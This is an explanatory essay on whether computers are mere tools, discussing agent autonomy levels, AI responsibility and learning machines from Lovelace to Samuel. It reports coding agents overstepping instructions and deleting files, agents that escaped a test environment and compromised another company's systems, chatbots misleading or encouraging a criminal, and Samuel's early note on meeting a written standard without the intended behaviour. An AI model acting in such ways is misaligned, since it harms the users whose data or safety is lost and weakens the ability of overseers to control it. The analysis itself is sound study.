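# Are computers merely tools, and would anyone deliberately give them independent judgement?

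## The argument and the words it depends on

The instrumental view of computers holds that a computer is a means to human purposes and has no purposes of its own. It is the everyday view, and it is older than the electronic computer: Ada Lovelace stated a version of it in 1843, writing about a calculating engine that Charles Babbage never finished. People who hold it often draw a conclusion about artificial intelligence (AI). A machine could come to think for itself only if someone built it that way, they reason, and nobody sensible would. In steps, the argument runs:

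1. Computers are tools that do only what people make them do.
2. So a machine will have independent judgement only if someone deliberately gives it independent judgement.
3. No one would do that.
4. So machines will not have independent judgement.

If the argument is sound, no machine will act against human wishes of its own accord. Machines could still do harm, but only because someone designed them badly or meant harm. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, describes the safety programme that follows from treating AI as a "mere tool": make sure the tools do what people intend, guard against human misuse, and prepare society for the kind of disruption other technologies have brought. The post accepts such plans for now but rejects the outlook behind them for the long term, because the operator of a sufficiently capable AI may not be able to keep it a mere tool.

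Recent incidents make this a practical question. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its pre-release tests had missed. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) discusses OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems. A defender of the instrumental view can describe both incidents as faults in a tool, like a crane dropping its load. Whether that description is good enough depends on how the machines work and on what "independent judgement" means.

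### Programs, trained models and agents

In a conventional program, a person writes every instruction. A payroll program multiplies hours by a rate, compares the result with a tax threshold and takes one branch or another. The processor carries out the steps in order, and the same input in the same state gives the same output. When the result is wrong, an engineer can in principle trace the error to a line that someone wrote. That person may not have foreseen how the line would combine with thousands of others, which is why programs have bugs.

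A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is made differently. It is a mathematical function with billions of internal numbers, called weights, that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training software compares the prediction with the piece that really came next and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then have people or automatic checks score the model's answers, and the software adjusts the weights again to make high-scoring answers more likely. People choose the data, the scoring and the shape of the function, but they don't write the rule by which the finished model answers a particular question, and they can't look that rule up in the weights as they could look up a line of code.

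An AI agent runs such a model in a loop. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes the loop for agents that work on software. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs it and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action, until the turn is complete. If an approval step is added, the harness displays the proposed command and waits for a person to accept it. Without this step, the same model with the same weights acts unsupervised.

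Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The definitions share the idea of a system that plans and carries out actions towards a goal with limited human supervision.

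### Automation, autonomy and agency

Automation is a simpler idea than autonomy or agency. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) notes that on a conveyor belt or a robot assembly line, engineers define both the goal and the means precisely in advance. The machine then repeats the same process.

A machine's autonomy is the degree to which it operates without human involvement. Philosophers also use the word to mean self-government, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) starts its account from that meaning. Using one word for both causes confusion, because a pump can run unattended for years without governing itself in any sense a philosopher would accept.

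Agency is harder to define. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, take it broadly to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and they count any impetus for action as an "intention" so that the word can apply to software. In practice, they measure agency by what a system can do. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with dozens of tools that asks its user before using any of them would have high agency and low autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on this and treats agency and autonomy as independent axes of design.

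Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy, each defined by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same agent, given the same tools and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked | Plans and directs all of the work |
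| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes a share of the tasks | Edits the plan, takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for preferences on the way | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | Says yes or no, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the logs, uses an emergency off-switch |

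Because the model and the tools stay the same throughout the table, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can work alone on simple tasks.

Usage data partly support this. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas capability alone should have produced jumps. But Anthropic also concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly produce the autonomy seen in practice. By default, Claude Code asks for approval of every action. Newer users turn this off in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions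 behind them do so in more than 40%. The model also sometimes stops to ask a question. These are one company's figures about its own product, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, it is a problem for step 2 of the argument, because there may be no single "someone" who gives a machine its independence.

At level 4, the agent must stop before consequential actions, so someone or something has to decide which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. If the user has not listed those actions, the agent decides, and then even the approval step depends on the machine's judgement.

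### Two meanings of independent judgement

That sorting is an example of discretion, which means settling cases by one's own assessment, without a rule that fixes the answer or a person who approves it. Judges have discretion too. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's contrast between rules, which either apply or do not, and principles, which have weight and which a judge must balance. A developer who trains a chatbot to be helpful and to avoid harm has given it principles. These conflict when a user describes symptoms and asks what to take, and the chatbot may suggest a medicine or refer the user to a doctor. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats this as a problem that law and AI share, since neither lawmakers nor developers foresee every case.

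In its weak sense, "independent judgement" means discretion, and in its strong sense it means that a system has goals of its own rather than only goals someone set for it. A warehouse manager with wide discretion over staff and stock still runs the warehouse for its owner, but a manager who starts running it for private gain has acquired a goal the owner never set.

People do not reliably distinguish choosing a method from choosing a goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 British and American participants a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI picks the method. In the last, the AI also picks the goal, having worked out that money would bring it influence. Participants rated the AI's causal role, out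 of 100, at 62 in the first version, 79.5 in the second and 78 in the third. The rating rose when the AI chose the method but barely changed when it also chose the goal. The study used a single fictional crime, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that people ordinarily use "it decided for itself" for both kinds of choice.

A system can also be autonomous without having ends of its own. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous when no one retains authority over it, wherever its goals came from. By that definition, an abandoned trading program is autonomous even if its former owner wrote every goal it has. *AI Narrative Breakdown* makes the defender's point that in all so-called autonomous systems, people outside the system set the goals and rules, and the system then pursues the task it is given.

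If "independent judgement" means having ends of one's own, step 3 is at its most plausible, since few buyers want a machine with its own projects. But the conclusion is then weaker than it seems, because a machine without its own ends could still use its discretion to do something nobody wanted. If the phrase means discretion, the conclusion would be reassuring, but step 3 looks doubtful, because anyone who tells an agent to "tidy this folder" lets it decide what counts as tidy. The argument is most persuasive to someone who takes the phrase to mean having its own ends in step 3 and discretion in step 4, but that shift makes it invalid. A defender can make it valid by keeping to one meaning throughout.

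Even if step 1 is true, step 2 needs a separate argument for the word "deliberately", because people make machines do many things by accident. This gap is familiar from bugs in conventional programs, and it is wider for trained models because nobody writes their behaviour.

### Four test cases

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set figure and switches the heating on or off. Lassiter and Bent would class it as reactive, because it has condition-action rules and no internal model of its surroundings. Its autonomy is high, since it can run all winter without anyone touching it, but it has no discretion, because the rule fixes every response and the householder chose the temperature. It still counts as an agent under the broad textbook definition, which requires only sensing and acting, so a machine can be an agent in that sense without having any discretion.

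A route planner is far more sophisticated and has less autonomy. It stores a map as a network of road segments, each with a value such as expected minutes, and searches for the path with the smallest total. It then displays the route and leaves the driving to a person, which makes it a small example of tool AI, meaning AI that works out options but takes no action. Its programmers never knew that it would send a particular driver over a particular bridge, but the rule of choosing the smallest total determines that route, so a machine's surprising output does not by itself show that it has discretion.

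The draughts program is like the one Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. It looks several moves ahead and scores each resulting position with a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, in which the f terms measure things like the difference in pieces. It adjusts the weights as it plays, and can come to play better than its author. During a game it moves without anyone's approval, though the programmer set the aim of winning. Whether it has discretion is harder to say, because a formula determines the move at any given moment, but no person chose the weights.

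Coding agents sometimes exceed their instructions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial and open-source agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords, and one of those, Claude Code, deleted every file in the folder. Across 500 such scenarios and some 7,500 runs, three products that let the agent proceed by default overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model used, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, which is good evidence for treating autonomy as a design choice. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports similar conduct in later tests, where agents modified unrelated files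 in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. Neither set of figures shows how often agents overstep in everyday use. Qu and colleagues, for instance, included only scenarios in which a careless agent would do more damage than a careful one.

The coding agent's autonomy therefore depends on the product and its settings. Its behaviour in the clean-up case can be explained without ends of its own, since it needed no goal beyond cleaning up, though other cases may be harder to interpret. The experiment is most informative about discretion. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the instructions specified what it could touch, but in 17.1% of them when Qu and colleagues deleted that passage and changed nothing else. Without the written rule, the agent had to infer the boundary from context, and no person checked the inference before the files were gone.

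## What it means to call a computer a tool

People who say that a computer is just a tool may be making any of three claims. The descriptive claim is that a computer has no purposes of its own. The moral claim is that people, not the machine, are responsible for what it does. The practical claim is that people should build computers as tools and treat them that way. Only the descriptive claim helps show that machines do nothing of their own accord, but people who defend the view that computers are just tools often argue for one of the other two.

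Someone can accept any one of these claims without the others. A dog's owner is liable when it bites someone, even though the dog has purposes of its own, so a person could accept the moral claim about computers and reject the descriptive one. A researcher may agree that no existing computer has purposes and still want to build one that does. Another person may think that computers have no purposes but that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause. The practical claim becomes more urgent if the descriptive one is in doubt, because a warning against building computers with purposes matters only if they can be built.

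People easily mix the descriptive claim with the practical one. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) is a reply to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said in a television interview that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, compares describing AI as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and rejects "collaborator" because collaboration needs partners of similar moral status. An agent, in Margaryan's view, acts with forethought and intention and reflects on its own conduct, which machines cannot currently do. This is the descriptive claim, and "currently" leaves room for it to become false. But Margaryan also makes the practical claim that AI should remain firmly under human control, and the "should" would be unnecessary if being a tool guaranteed that control.

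### Heidegger's definition

The classic philosophical discussion of the instrumental view is Martin Heidegger's 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology*. Heidegger wrote that everyone knows two answers to the question of what technology is. It is a means to an end, and it is a human activity. The two belong together because people set ends and find the means to them. He called this the instrumental and anthropological definition of technology and thought that nobody could deny it was correct. It fits a jet aircraft or a power station as well as a sawmill in the Black Forest.

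Heidegger thought that defining technology as a means to an end was correct but incomplete. A correct statement picks out something relevant about a thing without necessarily showing what the thing essentially is. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine is a means of making electricity, but that description leaves out how the plant changes the way people see the river. The old wooden bridge joined the banks and left the Rhine as it was, whereas the plant turns the Rhine into a supplier of water power. Heidegger called things seen this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept ready for further use. He called the way of seeing that turns everything into such stock "enframing", and he held that this, not any machine, was the essence of modern technology. He thought it applied to people too, and his examples were the phrase "human resources" and a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather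 but now serves the paper industry, whether he knows it or not.

None of this implies that machines have purposes. Hegel had defined the machine as an autonomous tool, and Heidegger answered that a machine, seen as standing-reserve, is "completely unautonomous". He doubts the instrumental view's account of the people using the tool, in which they choose an end and then look for a means. If he is right, technology already influences which ends occur to them. For example, a company that has learned to see its customers' questions as a backlog to clear will find a chatbot the obvious solution. Heidegger's full argument depends on a difficult theory of truth as "revealing", which many readers will not accept, but the point about the Rhine is plausible without it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) interprets his remedy, which was not to abandon technology, as learning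 to set it aside when that is appropriate. It adds that whether enframing still leaves people free to do so is debatable.

The essay therefore does not refute the descriptive claim. But it makes the practical claim harder to accept as a complete answer, because Heidegger was worried about the habit of treating everything as a means.

### Bryson's case for building servants

Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) gives the fullest defence of the practical claim. By "robots" she means any artificial entities that turn perception into action in the real world, including software such as a digital assistant that listens and talks. By "slaves" she means owned servants, not owned people. She makes four claims: it is good to have servants if nobody is dehumanised, a robot can be a servant without being a person, people may rightly own robots, and it would be wrong to let people think their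 robots are persons.

Bryson asks which metaphor for robots is correct, by which she means both accurate about what engineers are really producing and appropriate as a guide to what they should try to build and how companies should sell it. On accuracy, she argues that people determine a robot's goals, either directly or by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. She grants that an autonomous robot has its own motivational structure, but says people choose the motivations. This leaves open whether goals that people choose for a machine could still become its own.

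On appropriateness, she says builders have a duty to make robots that their owners owe nothing to. They should back up a robot's memory continuously off-site and mass-produce its body, so that nobody in a burning building hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot. They should avoid making robots look human where possible, and should let owners inspect a robot's program as well as talk to the robot.

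The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended, as a precaution, granting the rights of agency to anything whose behaviour is best understood as intentional. Bryson replies that this precaution also has drawbacks. People have limited time and attention for relationships, so giving some to a machine leaves less for other people. Institutions may also use a machine's supposed agency to avoid blame.

Her later work shows more clearly that the practical claim does not depend on the descriptive one. In *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) agrees with a critic that nobody should own a moral subject, meaning a being to which others owe moral consideration. But she argues that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture moral subjects. This is worth saying only if someone might succeed in making one. Bryson's *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* states the general principle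 that AI's place in society is a matter for "normative, not descriptive reasoning", because societies construct both their machines and their ethical systems.

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology and one of the best-known critics of the instrumental view, objects in *The Machine Question* (2012) that it classes every machine as a tool in advance, regardless of how the machine works or what it can do. This is a strong objection to the descriptive claim, because a claim about what machines are like should depend on facts about the machines. It is a weaker objection to Bryson's view, since she says openly that she is recommending a decision. But her recommendation can't reassure anyone about what machines will be like, because some people may ignore a duty not to build something.

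### Who answers for what a machine does

The moral claim needs an account of why a machine cannot answer for itself. Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from five conditions that philosophers of action typically require before they treat behaviour as an action open to moral judgement:

1. The agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
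3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

Computers easily meet the last four. If a program sends a signal that switches off a life-support machine, an internal state has caused an outward event that harms a patient. Johnson argues that computers fail the first because they have no mental states, and that even if we counted their internal states as mental, these would not include an intention that arises from freedom.

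Johnson does not conclude that computers are morally neutral. A running computer behaves from necessity, like a falling rock, but people designed it to behave that way for a reason. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute to the action, and Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover all three. This is what she means by calling computers moral entities but not moral agents. She adds that a machine considered by itself is an abstraction from a larger system of people, knowledge and working practices. On that view, it is a mistake to begin by asking whether a chatbot, taken alone, is to blame.

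Alberto Giubilini reaches a similar conclusion on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. He argues that, on the ordinary view, people can rely on tools but cannot trust them or hold them responsible. A climber may judge a rope and a friend's hand equally reliable, but would feel let down by a friend who made no effort to pull and would not feel betrayed by a rope.

If the machine can't answer for the harm, a person has to, but in 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can. He called this a responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the idea: the less people can control a complex technology or intervene in its behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies it to AI agents. A manufacturer normally answers for defects in its product, but neither the manufacturer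 nor the user who typed the request can foresee what a learning machine will do. The machine itself has no legal personhood and no guilty mind. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

This argument depends on the descriptive claim, because a machine with purposes of its own might be a candidate for blame. The gap is therefore a problem for people who hold both the descriptive and the moral claim, as most defenders of the instrumental view do.

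They can reasonably reply that fair blame does not require anyone to foresee the exact event. A dog's owner can be to blame for a bite without knowing whom the dog would bite. In the clean-up experiment by Qu and colleagues, no user could have predicted that a coding agent would delete a particular password file. But now that researchers have shown how often agents overstep when instructions set no boundary, anyone who runs one on a live system without an approval step is taking a known risk. On this reasoning, the gap is widest the first time a new kind of harm occurs and narrows with experience. It may never close completely, because new systems can fail in new ways.

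### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to distance itself from its chatbot. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within the week, but the airline refused the reduction. Its representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

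Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In the tribunal's words, the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this argument remarkable and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

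The decision supports the moral claim, but it doesn't settle the harder cases. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was using. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an "incremental development" from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The tribunal also based liability on fault, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not have to decide a case closer to Matthias's problem, in which a company takes reasonable care and its chatbot misleads someone anyway.

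### Whether talk of agents protects companies

For many defenders, the strongest reason to keep calling AI a tool is that doing otherwise lets people avoid responsibility for it. In the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, Dominik Schlienger argues that the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand. He calls the attribution of agency to AI "a cop-out from collective responsibility", and a convenient one for those who profit from it. He also argues that humans wrote every line of software code. This is weak support for a claim about trained models, because nobody wrote their weights, but his point about responsibility does not depend on it.

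Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, makes the same complaint with a fuller account of agency. He defines agency as requiring an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a real alternative, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems have none of these, he argues, and their apparent unpredictability comes from random settings that developers deliberately included, or from complexity and error. In his view, calling them agents diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that build, buy and use them. Rehak also argues that manufacturers and operators adjust a system when it fails to serve its purpose, which confirms that it is a tool. This last argument is not convincing, since employers also correct and retrain their staff. But it does show who has the power to change the system, and they are sensible candidates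 to answer for it.

Bryson's example of this diversion involves no advanced AI. At an unstaffed railway station, the ticket machine may work well and offer more languages than a clerk would. But if an early Sunday train fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved a salary and lowered the standard of service from what a person could reasonably do to what the machine can do, which depends largely on what the railway chose to pay.

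A description can have bad effects and still be true, but Krook thinks that "tool" is now inaccurate. A chatbot can tell a traveller which train to take from Paris to London, but an AI agent can book the seat. It can also hire people. Krook's example is RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents post jobs for human workers. One listing asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man called David outside a club in Barcelona. Some users have called the platform a scam, and Krook treats it as a prototype, but he argues that the same arrangement could be used to carry out a crime. A user might ask an agent for something lawful, and the agent might break the law to achieve it by hiring workers who each see one harmless piece of the plan. The workers have no criminal intent, the user did not ask for a crime, and the law does not recognise intent in software.

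Krook also describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen and received encouraging replies. The judge found that the replies were part of the reason for the crime. Krook argues that a human who had written them would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts require very little encouragement. Chail himself was guilty, but the law had no second defendant to hold responsible for the replies.

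Krook's solution nevertheless resembles Bryson's. He considers making AI agents themselves responsible but finds the idea unsatisfying in practice. Instead, he would make users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, meaning liable without proof of intent or negligence, and would punish people who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. So a person can reject the word "tool" and keep almost all of the moral claim, which weakens the charge that calling AI systems agents must excuse companies from responsibility. However, strict liability holds people liable without establishing whether they were at fault. Krook's proposals could therefore satisfy the moral claim if it is about compensation and punishment, but not if it is about deserved blame.

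### How people divide the blame

Courts often rely on common sense when they decide what caused a harm, so Carro and Lagnado tested how ordinary people judge causation. The bank-hacking experiment was one of five that varied the same story. Participants rated each party's causal role, its blame, and how far it could have foreseen the outcome.

In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user asked an AI to make money and that the AI chose to do it by hacking. They rated the AI at 78 for blame and 68 for foresight, compared with 45 and 38 for the user. These participants were evidently not applying the instrumental view, on which software has no foresight and bears no blame. The later experiments varied who made which choices and how the story described the AI.

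| Version of the story | Person's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 79.5 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | about 92 | 25–27 |
| User asks for money, story divides the AI into a language model and a tool that acts | 25 | 69 for the model, 78 for the tool |

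When the user ordered the crime, participants treated the AI much like an instrument and assigned most of the responsibility to the user. They assigned most of it to the AI when the AI chose the method. They still did not treat the AI quite like a person, giving it a responsibility rating of 79.5, compared with about 92 for a human who made the same choice.

The user does the same thing in the second and last rows. The only difference is that the story in the last row presents the AI as two components, yet the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25 and their blame from 50 to 28. This is some support for Schlienger and Rehak, since it suggests that the way a story describes a machine can move responsibility away from a person.

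In a further experiment with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story. In one version, the developer had learned from safety tests that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors, and the user then ordered the hacking. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised. Participants' ratings of the developer's causal role and blame did not differ significantly between the two versions, even though the AI chose the crime itself in the second. Adding the developer left ratings of the AI largely unchanged but lowered those of the user, especially in the second version.

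If real juries reason like this, companies would gain less from talk of AI agents than the defenders fear, and users might gain more. But Carro and Lagnado did not test the wording directly by giving participants the same events once with the word "tool" and once with the word "agent". The developer in their scenario was also careless in both versions, whereas Matthias's problem is about a developer who took every reasonable precaution.

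## Whether a computer only does what it is told

People usually state the first step of the argument more simply, as "a computer only does what it is told". Programmers say this to beginners whose code has just failed, meaning that the machine has done something nobody wanted. Sceptics also say it to people who worry about AI, but they mean that the machine won't do anything nobody wants. They can mean different things by it because "told" has more than one meaning.

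### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

In 1840, Babbage lectured in Turin on the Analytical Engine, his design for a general-purpose mechanical computer controlled by punched cards. The mathematician Luigi Menabrea wrote an account of the lecture in French. Lovelace's English translation appeared in August 1843, with her own notes, which were three times as long as the account. In the last note, Note G, she showed step by step how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that mathematicians use in many kinds of calculation.

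Ada Lovelace began Note G by warning readers against exaggerated ideas of what the Analytical Engine could do. As part of that warning, she made her famous remark that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", a passage reproduced in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*. She added that it could follow an analysis but could not anticipate new truths. Yet in an earlier note, she had suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work on. Directly after the remark, she predicted that the engine would also influence science indirectly, because preparing formulas for it would show them in a new light.

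One line of her table of steps, as printed, divides two quantities the wrong way round, so an engine that followed the table exactly would have produced a wrong answer instead of the result she wanted.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) treated Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea that machines can think. He said she was describing the machine she knew. She had no evidence that a machine could learn, but it didn't follow that no machine ever would. He then considered another version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what to expect. He thought people who deny this assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. That assumption is false, since someone can know every rule of chess without knowing whether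 White can force a win.

This rebuts the claim that machines never surprise us, but it does little to show that they are independent, because a route planner can also surprise its programmers.

Turing's other reply, at the end of the paper, goes further. He suggested writing a simpler program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that imitates an adult's. The teacher would send the machine reward and punishment signals. Its designers would build it to become less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. Turing said he had taught one such machine a few things, but that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

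Turing saw that the idea of a learning machine sounds paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react to anything that happens to it, so it is unclear how they could change. He answered that fixed rules govern the learning, while the rules that learning changes are less ambitious and only temporarily valid. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, which stays much the same while ordinary laws come and go. The programmer writes the fixed rules, but the others depend on how the machine is taught, and Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. He therefore found it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He added in a footnote that Lovelace herself had not written "only".

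### The obedient slave argument

Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, discussed the same saying in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, an essay in the 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*. He called it the "obedient slave argument", which holds that a computer cannot be intelligent because it can do only what someone tells it to do. Armer replied that this sets no limit on what people can tell a computer to do, and that they can tell it to learn.

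A computer does what it is told both when it multiplies hours by an hourly rate and when it tries small changes and keeps those that win more games. The first instruction determines the result, but the second determines only how the computer looks for one, and the person who gives it may have no idea what the computer will find.

*Can Computers Think?* (1977), which Creative Computing adapted partly from Armer's essay, quotes an unnamed researcher who calls it "intuitively obvious, indubitably true" that computers do only what they are programmed to do. The researcher says this supports none of the conclusions people usually draw from it, such as that a program can't be more intelligent than its programmer, or that the programmer can predict what it will do. Both conclusions assume that someone who can write general instructions for adapting to circumstances can also work out where those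 instructions lead after millions of operations. The researcher also compares a program to the biological endowment a person starts life with. Nobody thinks this endowment prevents people from learning or creating.

The computer industry promoted the idea that its machines only obeyed. Popular writers in the 1940s and 1950s called computers "giant brains", and manufacturers responded by insisting that their products did not think. They may have been right about the machines they were selling, but they also had a commercial reason to say so, because a business may hesitate to buy a machine that seems to threaten its managers. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that many researchers also shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because its human overtones provoked irrelevant emotional responses.

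### How Samuel's program learned to beat him

Arthur Samuel's draughts program had already shown that a machine could be told to learn. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

To choose a move, the program built a tree of possible continuations. It always looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and it looked further when captures were available, up to a limit of 20. It scored the positions at the ends of the branches and worked backwards, assuming that it would pick the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent would pick the lowest. For example, if one move allowed replies that led to scores of +20 or −7, and another allowed replies that led to +4 or +3, the program would play the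 second, because a competent opponent would answer the first with the reply that led to −7.

The score itself was a sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f measured some feature of the board, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each w was that feature's weight. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features but not their correct weights, and he did not specify whether each feature was good or bad. The program used 16 features at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve.

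It learned by comparing its earlier judgements with its later ones:

1. The program recorded its score for the current position.
2. After its own move and the opponent's reply, it looked ahead again and calculated a new score.
3. It subtracted the old score from the new one. If the difference was positive, the old score had probably been too pessimistic, and the features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight. If it was negative, the features that had counted against it did.
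4. For each feature, it updated a running record, C, of how well that feature had agreed with these differences.
5. It reset the weights in line with the records. A feature whose record turned negative had its sign reversed, and a feature that kept coming last went back to the reserve list.

The running record worked like an average:

C(new) = C(old) + (s − C(old)) / N

Here s is +1 if the feature and the difference had the same sign and −1 if they had opposite signs. N started at 16 and rose in stages to 256. A new feature began with C = 0, so a single agreement raised C only to 1/16, which kept one lucky move from making the feature dominant.

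For practice, the program played against itself under two names. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game and Beta kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a bad set of weights. The first seven practice games were extremely poor. By the third group of seven, some fairly good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games it was approaching what observers described as better-than-average play. Samuel had deliberately given it no standard openings, and its own were unconventional and often weak. By 1964, according to Burck, the program consistently beat Samuel.

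Samuel and the programmers who helped him wrote the program's instructions, but none of them chose the weights that produced a particular move. At least 20 features had the largest weight at some point in those 28 games, so Samuel could hardly have predicted which one would matter most.

But the program always counted having more pieces than its opponent as good, and learning could not change this. Samuel explained that if he had reversed the sign, so that having fewer pieces counted as good, the program would have played "give-away" draughts, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them. He described the sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

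He explained in a footnote why he had to fix it. The learning procedure rewarded scores that agreed with later scores, so a program could satisfy it perfectly by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and learn nothing about draughts. Including the piece advantage ruled this out. Samuel had noticed by 1959 that a learning machine might meet its designer's written standard without doing what the designer wanted.

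### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

In December 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lecture that took programs like Samuel's as a warning. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that what he saw as the ordinary person's view of machines should be "rejected in its entirety". On that view, nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, so a machine made by humans must always remain under human control.

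His evidence was that draughts programs could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and so escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. He granted that the programs could consider only a rigid list of factors. But he thought they were original in their tactics, which could be quite unforeseen, and even in how they weighted the factors in their strategy. He also granted that people might in principle understand everything a machine does, but they might understand it too late because machines work faster than people can react.

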